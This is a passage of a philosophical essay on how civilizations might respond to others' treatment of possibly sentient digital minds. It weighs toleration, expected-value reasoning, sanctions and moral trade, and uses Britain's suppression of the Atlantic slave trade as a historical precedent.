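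It is less clear that the outsiders must therefore tolerate the simulations. Rawls thinks reasonable people will not use political power to impose a whole religious or moral doctrine on others who reasonably reject it. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* describes Charles Larmore's view that this position does not rest on scepticism, so the outsiders may go on believing that the animals suffer. If they do, they may think that this suffering matters more than fairness to the makers. Pomona College's *Public Reason* discusses the same problem in religion, where someone who accepts the burdens of judgment may still doubt that they must be tolerant when salvation is at stake. It quotes Rawls's remark that Christianity made it possible to conquer people "to save their souls". Makers who think the simulated animals are not moral patients would see a war to rescue them in much the same way.

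Rawls wants people to justify their use of power to others as free and equal citizens, but nobody would ask a simulated mouse to accept a justification. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, makes a related point about Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to have a superintelligence do what human beings would want after long reflection. Someone has to choose whose wishes to include before the machine can combine them. Moret says that if the designers included only men, women would have good reason to object, even if the men might care about them equally after reflection. Similarly, an agreement between civilizations to tolerate one another's theories of consciousness leaves the treatment of simulated animals to parties that may not care about them.

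If toleration came before every judgement about moral status, slaveholders could have protected slavery by sincerely denying that slaves were fully human. Some of these judgements therefore have to come first. But nobody can establish the moral status of the disputed programs, so insisting on settling it first would only mean that each side imposed its own answer when it was strong enough.

Because the dispute is reasonable, the makers are not cruel, and outsiders should not punish them or treat them as an outlaw state. But this does not give the makers a right to continue. Suppose a hunter is about to shoot into a bush and has good reason to think it is empty, while a bystander has good reason to think there is a child in it. The bystander may shout, and perhaps push the gun aside, but may not shoot the hunter.

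The abortion debate shows how hard it is to leave moral status out of a political argument. *Justice and the Fetus* recounts a footnote in which Rawls wrote that women's equality as citizens outweighs both respect for human life and society's interest in reproducing itself. He hoped to reach a conclusion from political values alone, without relying on any religious or moral doctrine. Williams (2015), in *Public reason and prenatal moral status*, argues that citizens who follow Rawls's rules may note that fetuses do not meet the criteria of political personhood, and may then say nothing more about their status. According to Arrell (2019), in *Public Reason and Abortion*, Williams thinks this commits Rawls's followers to allowing abortion with little or no restriction throughout pregnancy. Friberg-Fernros (2010), in *Abortion and the Limits of Political Liberalism*, concludes that even arguments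 that avoid the question of status depend on doctrines that some reasonable people reject.

Silence about the simulated animals would similarly favour the makers, who already control them, but it would be harder to defend. A pregnant woman has a strong claim over her own body, and many people think that claim would matter even if the fetus were a person. The makers would lose only some forecasts if the animals were protected.

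### One per cent of a billion

If the outsiders cannot find out whether the animals suffer, they can try to act on the probability. Suppose they give a credence of 1 per cent to the claim that the animals can suffer, and the makers run a billion of them. The expected number of suffering animals is

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000.

Most people would accept some inconvenience to spare ten million animals, so the doubt is no excuse for doing nothing. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long similarly argue that people should give moral consideration to any system with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. They set the threshold at 0.1 per cent. Caviola and Saad note that this is meant to be generous to sceptics, since Sebo and Long think the chance that some AI systems will be conscious by 2030 is much higher. But in a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median researcher wanted to be 65 per cent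 confident before giving an AI system any moral consideration, and the median member of the public 67 per cent. So two civilizations could agree on the probability and still disagree about how high it must be before anyone has to act, which is a further disagreement about value.

The same arithmetic can also favor a war. Imagine a raid that would certainly kill a million of the makers' citizens and would have an even chance of freeing all the animals. In expectation, it would free five million animals that can suffer. If each of them counted for as much as a citizen, the expected benefit would outweigh the deaths. But the animals run on similar programs, so probably either all of them can suffer or none can. The raid would therefore kill a million people for a one-in-200 chance of rescuing anyone from suffering.

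Someone who cares only about expected totals would accept that gamble. Most people hold stricter views about killing and would want to know that there were victims before killing anyone to save them. The figure of 1 per cent is also unreliable, since the outsiders could not easily tell it from 0.001 per cent. If the makers ran a trillion animals, a credence of 0.001 per cent would produce the same ten million expected victims. Digital populations can grow so large that almost any suspicion seems to justify almost anything. Sebo and Long's threshold would exclude the smallest suspicions without ruling out the raid. But they argue only for moral consideration, which means weighing a being's interests and falls far short of permission to attack.

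### The same reasoning in a rival's hands

Suppose our descendants spread through space and end a billion programs every day, including game characters, assistants that have finished a task, and old versions of software. A rival civilization thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that ending one of these programs kills a person. By its estimate, our descendants commit ten million expected killings a day. They would probably find the accusation ridiculous, but when they accuse another civilization, the makers of the disputed programs may feel the same way.

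Another rival might object to our descendants creating minds at all. Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that human colonization of space would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness. He argues that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and that using more would allow vastly more computation, which would increase total suffering unless suffering were exceedingly rare in it. A rival that accepted this estimate and cared only about reducing suffering would have a reason to stop our descendants before they began colonizing space.

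Tomasik thinks people who share his concern should let others colonize space in return for stronger safeguards against suffering, rather than fight them, because they would have very little chance of winning outright. A rival with overwhelming force might not need to compromise.

He also quotes the space settlement advocate Marshall Savage, who wrote that failing to spread life would be "a crime of unutterable magnitude". A third civilization that agreed with Savage could attack our descendants for leaving planets empty. No policy on creating minds could satisfy both Savage and a rival that wanted no suffering at all.

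The outsiders may still be right about the simulated animals, but they cannot claim a right to use force on a 1 per cent credence without granting the same right to civilizations whose theories they think are mad. Few civilizations would accept that as a general rule.

### Four rules for acting under doubt

One possible rule is to defer to the civilization that made the minds. Walzer's point about foreigners' ignorance gives this rule little support, because running a program gives the makers no special insight into which theory of consciousness is right. They also have a motive to choose a convenient theory. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) draws on attitudes to animals and includes economic factors among the influences on how people will perceive AI consciousness. Full deference would let the makers remove protection from any mind by adopting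 a theory on which it feels nothing, just as they could by excluding it from membership if they were allowed to decide who is a member.

The opposite rule is to treat anything that any party considers a moral patient as one. This would protect the animals, but also almost everything else. A single civilization that accepted a theory that very simple systems are conscious could forbid its neighbours to use computers. The rule can also make contradictory demands, if one civilization thinks that deleting a program is murder and another thinks that leaving it running is torture. It works better as a rule about what to investigate. Any civilization could ask for a study of programs it was worried about, and nobody would have to act on its theory in the meantime.

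A neutral panel could carry out such studies. It would work best on questions of fact, where all parties could check its reports against the code. Its verdict on consciousness would depend on what its members already believed. Shiller and colleagues got an average result of 8 per cent for the language models whether they weighted the thirteen views equally or by how plausible thirteen experts found them, so a panel might not have to agree on how to weight the theories. But it would still need a starting probability, and no expert can supply one that everybody should accept. The panel would be more honest if it published the full range of results, theory by theory. It would have no special authority on questions of value.

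The remaining rule is to allow only precautions that impose little burden while the doubt lasts. Jonathan Birch develops a more careful version in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it can feel, and shows enough about the risks to its welfare for people to design and assess precautions. He doesn't require agreement on a probability. He argues that people should take precautions in proportion to the risk, and that panels of ordinary citizens should judge what is proportionate, because that question involves values as well as science.

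The makers of the disputed programs have several easy options. They could switch off the animals' pain signals in every run where the forecast does not depend on them, and end each run as soon as they had their answer. Where a coarser model would do, they could use one that is not conscious under any serious theory. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly advise against creating artificial minds whose moral status is in doubt. After ending a run, the makers could also store the programs instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early AI systems so that people can benefit them later, and the makers could likewise give a stored animal a better life if they changed their minds.

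If the animals do suffer, cheap precautions will leave much of the suffering in place, because some forecasts may depend on animals starving. This serious objection shows that "low-cost" should not be a fixed limit. Makers who think the chance of suffering is 50 per cent should give up far more than makers who put it at 1 per cent. Birch's requirement that precautions be proportionate allows for this. The rule also limits outsiders, who may ask for precautions and criticize makers who refuse them, but may not justify an invasion as a precaution.

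Proportionate precautions, with a panel to establish the facts, are the best of these options for the disputed programs. Forcible intervention should require stronger evidence, such as agreement among nearly all serious theories that the minds suffer. It should not also require the makers' agreement. The makers of the tormented prisoners admit that their victims are in agony, but if that admission exposed them to attack, they would have a strong incentive to adopt a theory of consciousness under which the prisoners don't suffer.

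## Britain's naval suppression of the Atlantic slave trade as a precedent

Between 1807 and 1867, Britain used treaties, payments, courts and warships to try to stop the Atlantic slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Hardly anyone denied that the people in the ships could suffer, but governments disagreed about whether one state could stop another's merchants from buying and selling them.

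Before suppressing the slave trade, Britain had been its biggest participant. According to Kaufmann and Pape, British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies, which relied on slave labour, grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807 but left slavery legal in the colonies until the 1830s, so for about a quarter of a century Britain policed other countries' slave ships while its own subjects owned slaves. Britain's hands were not clean enough to meet the standard that Cochrane and Cooke propose for interveners.

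### Seizures in wartime

The war against Napoleon gave the Royal Navy a legal reason to search ships, and in 1808 it sent two vessels to look for slave ships off West Africa, a force that grew into the West Africa Squadron. Captains took captured ships to Freetown in the British colony of Sierra Leone, where a court under Chief Judge Robert Thorpe decided whether to confiscate them. The captors earned a bounty for the captives. *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (Helfman, 2006) describes how Thorpe came to argue that slave traders, like pirates, were enemies of all mankind, and that any state could therefore seize them anywhere.

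Many of the ships were Spanish, and Spain was by then Britain's ally. An agent for the merchants of Havana complained that the court had condemned more than two hundred Spanish ships. Owners had a year and a day to appeal, but the British held the captains at Freetown without letting them write home, so some owners learned of a capture only after the deadline. In October 1815 an admiralty judge advised the foreign secretary that no English court had ever approved the seizure of genuinely Spanish slave ships.

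Britain paid for these seizures. Under a treaty of January 1815, it gave Portugal £300,000, and Portugal agreed to stop trading in slaves north of the equator. Under a treaty of 1817, it gave Spain £400,000, and Spain agreed to end its trade by 30 May 1820. Helfman describes both sums as compensation, but Britain was clearly also paying for the two countries' promises to limit or end the trade.

### Two judges who condemned the trade

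In March 1816 a British cutter, the *Queen Charlotte*, captured the French slaver *Le Louis* off what is now Liberia. The French crew resisted, and eight British sailors and three Frenchmen died. The Freetown court condemned the ship, and its owners appealed to the High Court of Admiralty in London. According to the law report, *Le Louis* (1817), the Crown argued that France had promised by treaty to abolish the trade, so French law presumably forbade it. The Crown's lawyers added that claimants who had shed blood could not ask a court to return the tools of their crime. The owners' lawyer replied that the attackers were responsible for the bloodshed.

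The judge, Sir William Scott, was an avowed abolitionist, according to Securing Europe's *The ‘melancholy transaction’. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817*. He nevertheless ordered the ship's return, for these reasons:

1. In peacetime no state may search another's ships on the high seas unless they are pirates or a treaty allows it.
2. Slave traders are not pirates. Pirates attack everyone, while slave traders deal with particular countries and alarm nobody else.
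3. The law of nations consists of what states have long practised and agreed to, and states had long practised the slave trade.
4. France had refused to give Britain a right of search by treaty.
5. Britain therefore had to return what it had taken and leave the owners to French justice.

Scott warned Britain against "a moral crusade of converting other nations by acts of unlawful force".

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *The Antelope* in 1825. An American patrol had seized a ship carrying about 280 Africans, and the consuls of Spain and Portugal claimed many of them as their countrymen's property. Chief Justice John Marshall said that scarcely anyone would deny that the trade was contrary to the law of nature, since everyone has a right to the fruits of their own labour. But he held that a judge must follow the law of nations, which is determined by general usage. Europe and America had carried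 on the trade for nearly two centuries without censure, so in his view every nation had acquired a right to take part. He added that "Russia and Geneva have equal rights", so each nation could give up this right only for itself. The American courts eventually sent most of the surviving Africans to Liberia as free people, but treated a few dozen as Spanish property.

Scott and Marshall held that a good cause does not give one state jurisdiction over another's subjects, though they did not say that outsiders should be indifferent to the trade. This is a serious argument, since a navy that may board any ship it thinks wicked can use that power for purposes other than freeing slaves. Its weakness is that it counts only the consent of governments. Marshall thought that a right created by the consent of all could be taken away only by consent, but the captives had never consented to anything. If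 usage is the test and nearly every civilization owns created minds, then owning them is lawful, whatever the minds want.

### Searching with and without permission

Thorpe's approach had failed in court, so Britain relied on treaties. Its treaties with Portugal and Spain in 1817, and with the Netherlands in 1818, let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships for slaves. Courts of Mixed Commission, with judges from both countries, sat at Freetown, Havana and elsewhere between 1819 and 1871. They could confiscate a ship and free the captives without appeal, but they had no jurisdiction over the captain and crew, whom they handed over to their own governments.

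Slavers evaded the treaties by changing flags. Many chose the American flag because the United States would not let British warships search its vessels. In 1824, according to a note in the U.S. Reports, the two countries signed a convention to treat slave trading as piracy under both their laws, and Parliament promptly passed the necessary act. But the American Senate then insisted on amendments that Britain would not accept. The United States agreed to mutual search only in 1862, during its civil war.

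France allowed mutual search in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused so much anger that the two governments suspended the agreement in 1845. Kaufmann and Pape think the quarrel helped push Britain into an alliance with Russia that it would rather have avoided. They also suggest that this alliance contributed to the Crimean War by encouraging the tsar to expect British tolerance. That chain of causes is long enough to doubt, but the suppression campaign certainly damaged Britain's relations with France.

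From the late 1830s Britain also acted without permission. An Act of 1839 authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships, and three years later Portugal agreed to a treaty that satisfied Britain. When Brazil announced that it would withdraw from its treaty of 1826, Parliament passed a similar Act against Brazilian ships in 1845. According to its headnote, *Le Louis* had established that an Act of Parliament inconsistent with the law of nations could not affect the rights of foreigners. Britain answered that Portugal and Brazil had broken their promises to end the trade, which Brazil had also agreed to treat as piracy. This was a better case than Thorpe's, because it relied on something those governments had signed. But Britain was still judging its own complaint, and it chose weak countries to enforce it against. In 1841 it had claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag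 were really American, but it backed down when the United States objected.

### Brazil in 1850 and Lagos in 1851

Brazil had banned slave imports in 1831, but for most of the next twenty years its officials did little to enforce the ban. By the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s, although the British navy had about thirty ships on the coast. Britain was partly to blame, because in 1846 it had ended the duties that favoured sugar from its own colonies, which raised demand for Brazilian and Cuban sugar and therefore for slaves.

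In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and the depots on shore, and in some places pursued slavers inland. In September Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and this time enforced it. Within two or three years the trade to Brazil had almost ended.

Historians disagree about why the slave trade to Brazil ended. Needell (2002), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, traces the debate to Leslie Bethell, who argued in 1970 that British pressure ended it. Later historians pointed instead to slaveholders' fear of revolts and of yellow fever, but Needell doubts these explanations. *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil* (2010) describes another school, which credits Brazilian statesmen who wanted social stability and responded skilfully to Britain's actions. *British Empire and the Suppression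 of the Slave Trade to Brazil* points to changes in the world economy.

The British attacks very likely mattered, since Brazil had ignored its own ban for two decades and acted within three months of them. But the navy could not have watched every beach for long. Brazilian police and judges kept the trade closed, and their government had to decide that this was worth a quarrel with powerful planters. The most likely explanation is that British force changed what the Brazilian government thought prudent, and that a government with less control over its coast could not have kept the trade closed.

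Britain next targeted Lagos, a major slave port in what is now Nigeria. Its ruler, Kosoko, had driven out his uncle Akitoye, who promised to end the trade if the British restored him. A first attack failed in November 1851. In December warships bombarded the town, Kosoko fled, and within days Akitoye signed a treaty against the trade. Ten years later Britain threatened to bombard Lagos again if Akitoye's son refused to cede it, and then annexed it.

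Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britain did not fight the slave trade to gain territory. Its West African bases were far from its valuable trade routes and had almost no other use, and nobody in 1807 could have foreseen the later European scramble for Africa. Their argument is convincing about the campaign's origins, but in Lagos an intervention against the slave trade turned into colonial rule within a decade. Later colonizers also used the antislavery cause for their own ends. King Leopold, who owned the Congo, had presented himself to Europe as an enemy of slave traders.

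### What it achieved and what it cost

The most commonly cited figures are that the squadron seized about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. They come mainly from court and naval records, so they are fairly reliable for what happened to captured ships. The historian David Eltis estimated in 1987 that about one slaving voyage in five ended in capture. He later helped build the Slave Voyages database, which reconstructs voyages from shipping and court records and adds estimates for undocumented voyages. By its estimates, about three million people left Africa as slaves after 1807.

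The navy therefore freed only about one in twenty of the captives. It seized a larger share of the ships because later treaties let captains take vessels equipped for slaving, with chains or extra water casks, before any captives were on board. These seizures probably kept some voyages from being planned, but nobody can count those voyages.

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the Atlantic slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest. They count Brazil's decision in 1850 and Cuba's in 1867 as British achievements, so giving Brazilian politicians more of the credit would lower the British share.

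They also estimate that about 5,000 British people died, mostly of disease. They take this total from earlier historians, and it includes soldiers, officials and members of inland expeditions as well as sailors. That is roughly one British death for every thirty people freed from the ships. This is a high death toll for a rescue, but not obviously a disproportionate one, and the ratio leaves out everyone the campaign saved from capture.

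The best-known estimate in "Explaining Costly International Moral Action" (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) is that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income every year for sixty years. This figure combines several kinds of loss, although the items in the paper's table add up to slightly more. Most of it is business that Britain gave up, such as selling slaves and supplying the West Indian colonies. Ships, diplomacy and courts account for only 0.05 per cent of national income. Much of the total is thus the cost of Britain's own reform. A civilization that depended on created minds would have to bear that kind of cost before it interfered with anyone else, but one that had never profited from them could avoid it.

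Britain's willingness to bear such a burden is hard to explain if states act only from self-interest. Kaufmann and Pape find that the antislavery movement's core supporters, Protestants outside the established church, cared less about a universal human community than about cleansing England of sin and corrupt privilege. They were never a majority, but elections were close and both parties needed them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols. They found that principled opposition to the trade was the main reason members voted to keep them. These findings are compatible, since principle can explain the members' votes even though governments listened to the movement because they needed its supporters.

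Kaufmann and Pape warn that if costly moral campaigns abroad usually grow out of movements to purify society at home, the next one may serve a morality that most other people dislike. Among value civilizations, the one most willing to make sacrifices for an intervention might also have the strangest beliefs about what needs saving.

### The people taken off the ships

By 1850 about 40,000 freed people lived in and around Freetown. Few could go home, because slavers had often brought them hundreds of miles to the coast and might seize them again on the way back. The 1807 Act let British officials enlist them in the army or navy, or apprentice them to an employer for up to fourteen years, without their consent. Helfman quotes Thorpe, by then a critic of the arrangement, mocking an Act that could "free and enslave at the same moment".

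Officials also shipped thousands to the West Indies as contract labourers and put some of them under heavy pressure to go. In Cuba and Brazil, people the mixed courts had declared free often worked for years under masters who treated them much as slaves. Those who stayed in Sierra Leone were not always safe either. Kidnappers sold three freed men back into slavery, and a British ship happened to intercept the vessel carrying them. After the men told their story, the governor sent a naval expedition against the local chiefs.

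By Walzer's rules for rescuers, Britain did well when it stopped the ships but much worse in its treatment of the captives afterwards. Freedom in Freetown was still far better than slavery on a Cuban sugar plantation. But officials did not have to ask the captives what they wanted, and many would surely have chosen something other than a long apprenticeship.

### Whether slavery had ever led to an intervention

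Walzer wrote in 1980 that, so far as he knew, enslavement had never been the occasion, or "even the pretext", for a military intervention. Britain's attacks on Brazil in 1850 and Lagos in 1851 clearly count against this claim. Kaufmann and Pape call the attack on Brazil a short undeclared war, and its purpose was to stop the slave trade. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) argues that the fight against the trade led to a new idea of intervention, in which states used military force to enforce a humanitarian norm.

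Walzer could answer that his exception concerns a government that enslaves its own citizens or subjects. Britain attacked Brazil for importing Africans but did not free the slaves already there, and Brazilian slavery lasted until 1888. He could say the same of the bombardment of Algiers in 1816, when a British and Dutch fleet forced the ruler to release his Christian slaves, because most of these slaves were foreigners whom his corsairs had captured.

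Walzer's remark is wrong about pretexts. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, Mussolini's government cited Ethiopian slavery as one of its justifications, though few people believed this was its real reason. At most, the remark is defensible as a claim that nobody has sincerely gone to war mainly to free the slaves inside another state. Walzer's theory does not depend on the remark, because he bases the exception to non-intervention on what slavery does to self-determination. But the history shows that the exception is more open to abuse than he supposed.

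The distinction between the trade and slavery also matters in practice. A ship on the high seas is in nobody's territory, and a crew that boards it can free the captives without governing anyone. To free the slaves on a Brazilian plantation, Britain would have had to occupy the country or persuade its government to change the law. Britain made one attempt to free slaves already on land, in Cuba, where it appointed David Turnbull, a committed abolitionist, as consul-general in 1840. He was to press the Spanish authorities to register existing slaves, so that a court could identify and free any who had arrived illegally. Kaufmann and Pape call the effort a disaster. After a slave revolt in 1844, the authorities turned harshly on free black people, and in 1845 a new law forbade anyone to search plantations for illegally imported slaves.

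*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against turning the naval campaign into a myth. It concludes that liberals should use force sparingly and rethink the alternatives, without expecting them to be easy. The record supports this, since patrols alone did not stop the trade and interference on land sometimes made things worse.

### How far the precedent reaches

The legal position of created minds could closely resemble that of the Africans on the *Antelope*. The makers of the tormented prisoners would claim them as property acquired legally under their own law, as the Spanish and Portuguese consuls claimed the Africans. Civilizations would probably have no shared law against such treatment. The intervener might well have kept such minds itself until recently, and others would suspect its motives, as the French and Americans suspected that Britain wanted to control the seas. Makers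 could also move their programs to a civilization that had signed no treaty against the practice, as slavers sailed under the flags of countries that had signed none.

The mixed courts are the part of the campaign most worth imitating. Two civilizations could give each other's inspectors access to their computers and set up a court with judges from both. Like the mixed courts, it could release the minds it found and leave the punishment of their makers to the makers' own government. Makers would find this easier to accept than a foreign power that also wanted to punish them. This arrangement would still need their agreement, and the United States refused to agree to mutual search for more than forty years.

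Paying rescuers a bounty for each digital mind would be a mistake, because they could copy the minds before handing them over and collect more money. The navy's captains could not inflate their bounties this way, since they could not increase the number of captives on a ship.

The campaign also relied on slave ships having to cross an ocean, where patrols could spot, stop and search them. Created minds may never cross neutral space, because their makers can use them in the same building where they create them. An outsider who wanted to inspect the makers' computers would have to enter their territory, as the British did in Brazil, without yet knowing whether there was anything to find.

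The enslaved could also speak for themselves and fight. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an account of his life in 1789 that helped turn British opinion against the trade. Slaves won a revolution in Haiti, and a revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped discredit the planters, whose militias responded by killing hundreds of black people and burning chapels. The tormented prisoners can plead but cannot revolt, and the contented workers would tell any visitor that they had no complaint. The simulated animals in the disputed programs can neither plead nor revolt. The doubt about whether they feel anything has no close parallel in the slave trade, since most Britons thought slavery immoral long before they were willing to act against it.

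The greatest difference is in how an enslaved population is maintained. In Brazil, too few enslaved children were born and survived to replace the people who died, so planters depended on new captives, and slavery began to shrink once imports stopped. In the United States, the enslaved population grew three- to fourfold between the end of legal imports in 1808 and the Civil War, without significant imports from abroad. Makers who hold a template and spare hardware are in the American planters' position, because they could go on copying the minds they already had even if a blockade kept them from buying new designs.

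## Trade conditions and payments as alternatives to force

Besides sending warships, Britain paid Portugal and Spain for promises to limit or end their slave trades. Outsiders who cannot or should not use force might still pay for such promises, or refuse to do business with makers who mistreat the minds they create.

### Whether refusing to trade is interference

A customer who leaves a shop because it treats its staff badly does not interfere in the shop's affairs, since people are not normally entitled to a stranger's business. A civilization that imposes sanctions on the prisoners' makers does more than stop buying from them, because its government also forbids its own citizens to deal with foreigners who want to deal with them. The political philosopher Cécile Fabre accepts in *Economic Statecraft* (2018) that such measures interfere with free trade and with the internal affairs of states.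 According to Barry's review of the book, she thinks people have a presumptive right to trade across borders, so anyone who blocks trade needs a justification.

Her main justification is that trade can make merchants complicit in somebody else's wrong. Everyone has a duty not to violate human rights and a duty not to help others violate them. Merchants who sell weapons to a murderous regime break the second duty, so a government can stop the sale without violating their rights. Selling the regime luxuries contributes less directly, by making life easier for its leaders while the violations continue. By this reasoning, outsiders may stop their merchants from selling computer chips to the prisoners' makers, but have a weaker case for stopping sales of paintings. In another review of *Economic Statecraft*, Hecht (2020) sets out Fabre's grounds for imposing burdens on people who contribute nothing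 to the wrong. Some of them owe the victims help anyway, and for others, such as innocent citizens of the target state, the burden may be the lesser evil.

Wenar (2008), in *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, makes a similar argument about buyers, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A country's oil and minerals belong to its people.
2. A ruler who seizes them and sells them without the people's consent is selling stolen goods.
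3. Under the rules of world trade, whoever controls an oil field can nevertheless pass on legal title to the oil, and importing states enforce that title.
4. So importing states help the ruler to steal, and their consumers buy stolen goods.

In *We All Own Stolen Goods* (Cato Unbound, 2008), Wenar describes dictators and insurgents who terrify people into submission and keep the proceeds. Minds forced to work have at least as good a claim to what they make as citizens have to oil, which nobody made. Outsiders who buy what these minds make would therefore be buying stolen labour.

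The New Rambler's *What Our Dollars Fuel* questions whether enforcing property rights makes a state complicit so easily. If a factory owner drinks away his profits, few people would blame the law that protects his factory. But the drinker harms mainly himself, and his factory would exist without the drinking, whereas Wenar's dictator must take what he sells from somebody else.

Wenar also proposes taxing imports from countries that keep buying such resources, with the revenue held in trust for the people robbed. Wellman replies in Cato Unbound's *Stolen Goods, Dirty Hands* (2008) that if he buys a bicycle from Jill knowing she stole it from Jack, his hands are dirty however much he pays into a trust. That seems right about the buyer's guilt, though Jack would presumably still want the money. Outsiders who bought forecasts from the makers of the disputed programs could similarly pay into a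 fund to give the simulated animals better lives later. The fund might help the animals, but paying into it would not excuse the purchase if they can suffer.

The makers might answer that outsiders can coerce them without touching their property, by controlling something they need. Locke argued in his *First Treatise* that a rich man who withholds food from a starving one to make him a vassal acts no more justly than a strong man who holds a dagger to a weak man's throat and offers him death or slavery. Suppose the makers depend on the outsiders for parts that keep their power stations running. If the outsiders stop selling the parts until the makers free the prisoners, the makers have little real choice, and this counts as intervention. But it isn't necessarily wrong, because the outsiders, unlike Locke's rich man, are using their control to get prisoners freed and not to take away anyone's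 freedom.

Harm to everyone else who needs the power is more worrying. A civilization short of energy would probably cut its created minds' running time before its own comforts. Less running time could be a mercy for prisoners in constant agony, but it would be a loss for the contented workers. Devpolicy Blog's *The human rights effect of economic sanctions* (2023) reports evidence that sanctions make target governments more repressive. Fabre thinks that doing wrongful harm is generally worse than wrongly allowing it, so governments that are unsure of the effects should prefer narrow sanctions on those who contribute most to the violations. Barry objects that a state whose citizens trade with the regime does more than allow harm, because it protects the regime's title to what the regime sells. He is right, but his objection supports only ending that trade. A general embargo would need a justification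 closer to the one for force.

Outsiders could avoid some of these problems by attaching conditions to a benefit the makers have never had. Tan gives the example of the European Union, which requires liberal and democratic reforms from countries that want to join. A country that stays out keeps whatever it had before.

### Seal products and forced labour

In 2009 the European Union banned the sale of most seal products because many Europeans objected to how hunters kill seals. Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules restrict discrimination between countries' goods. The rules exempt measures that are "necessary to protect public morals", as long as a state does not apply them arbitrarily or discriminate unjustifiably in applying them.

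In May 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body, its appeals tribunal, accepted that concern for the seals was a matter of public morals. Canada had argued that the EU tolerated similar suffering in its own slaughterhouses and deer hunts. The tribunal answered that a state may choose different levels of protection even for similar moral concerns.

The EU lost on how it applied the ban. It had exempted hunts by Inuit and other indigenous peoples, and nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified, while most of Canada's and Norway's did not. The tribunal found that the EU had failed to reconcile this exemption with its concern for seals, which can suffer as much in an Inuit hunt. The exemption's terms were also vague enough that commercial hunts could qualify, and the EU had done much more to help Inuit in Greenland use the exemption than Inuit in Canada. In 2015 the EU kept the ban but required that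 exempted hunts be conducted with due regard for the seals' welfare.

The ruling lets a state act on its own public's morals without first persuading the exporter that seals matter. A similar rule between civilizations would let outsiders refuse forecasts from the disputed programs without proving that the animals feel anything. But it would also protect a civilization that refused to buy anything made by artificial minds because it considered them all an abomination. The tribunal left open how far a state's moral concern may reach beyond its own territory, since neither side had argued the point. The requirement of fair application is the most useful part of the ruling, because outsiders who banned one neighbour's forecasts but bought the same kind from an ally would have trouble claiming that they cared about the animals.

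The EU's Regulation 2024/3015, which deals with people, bans the sale in the EU, and the export from it, of any product made with forced labour at any stage, including products made in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024, but the ban is due to apply only from 14 December 2027. Authorities will have to establish that forced labour took place. They can inspect a site abroad only if the company consents and the government there does not object, but if either withholds information, they may decide on the other facts available. Under such a rule, makers could keep inspectors out, but doing so might not protect their sales.

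The regulation uses the International Labour Organization's 1930 definition of forced labour, which is work that a person has not volunteered for and does under threat of a penalty. The makers of the contented workers threaten nobody, and the workers are eager to serve, so their products would probably pass. The regulation would not affect the makers of the tormented prisoners if they tormented the prisoners for some purpose other than producing exports. Makers could also export only goods made without forced labour and use the rest at home. A rule about products keeps outsiders from buying goods made through abuse, but most of the abuse may continue.

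### Paying makers to stop

Outsiders could instead offer makers something they value more than the practice. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria cares a great deal about animals, and Paul cares about global poverty but not about animals. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

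Suppose the makers gain 3 from a practice, measured in goods both sides value, and the outsiders would pay up to 10 to end it. Any price between 3 and 10 leaves both sides better off than without a deal. At a price of 5, the makers gain 2 and the outsiders gain 5. A different price would divide the total gain of 7 differently.

Ord calls the outcome without a deal the default, and a trade must be better than the default by both parties' standards. In a part of *Better Futures* written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill expects such trades to be possible for digital minds. If most people care little about these minds but could treat them better with little sacrifice, a minority that does care could pay for a large improvement.

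Outsiders who bought the prisoners' freedom would be rewarding the people who tormented them. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it similarly paid the slaveholders £20 million and gave the slaves nothing. Still, the prisoners would surely rather be freed this way than wait for a deal that punished their makers.

Ord thinks moral trade needs two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is keeping its promise, which is hard to verify when a maker can restart a deleted mind from a hidden copy. He suggests occasional checks and having a third party hold money that either side forfeits if it breaks the deal. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing anyway. If the makers were about to close the prison because a new machine had made it useless, the outsiders would be paying for nothing. No contract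 can settle what the makers would otherwise have done, and they might not know themselves.

### Creating suffering in order to be paid

Once civilizations expect payment, one of them could create suffering just to sell its removal. Suppose a prison of tormented minds costs 1 to set up and is of no other use to its owner. Outsiders would give up to 10 to close it, and they pay 5. The owner makes a profit of 4, and the outsiders think they have gained because they paid less than their maximum. But if nobody had expected them to pay, the owner would have had no reason to set up the prison, and they would have kept the 5. The minds also suffer until the prison closes.

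The scheme is profitable on average if the chance of payment is above one in five, since 0.2 × 5 = 1, the cost of the prison. Copying could make the prison far cheaper. If it cost only 0.01, any chance above one in 500 would be enough.

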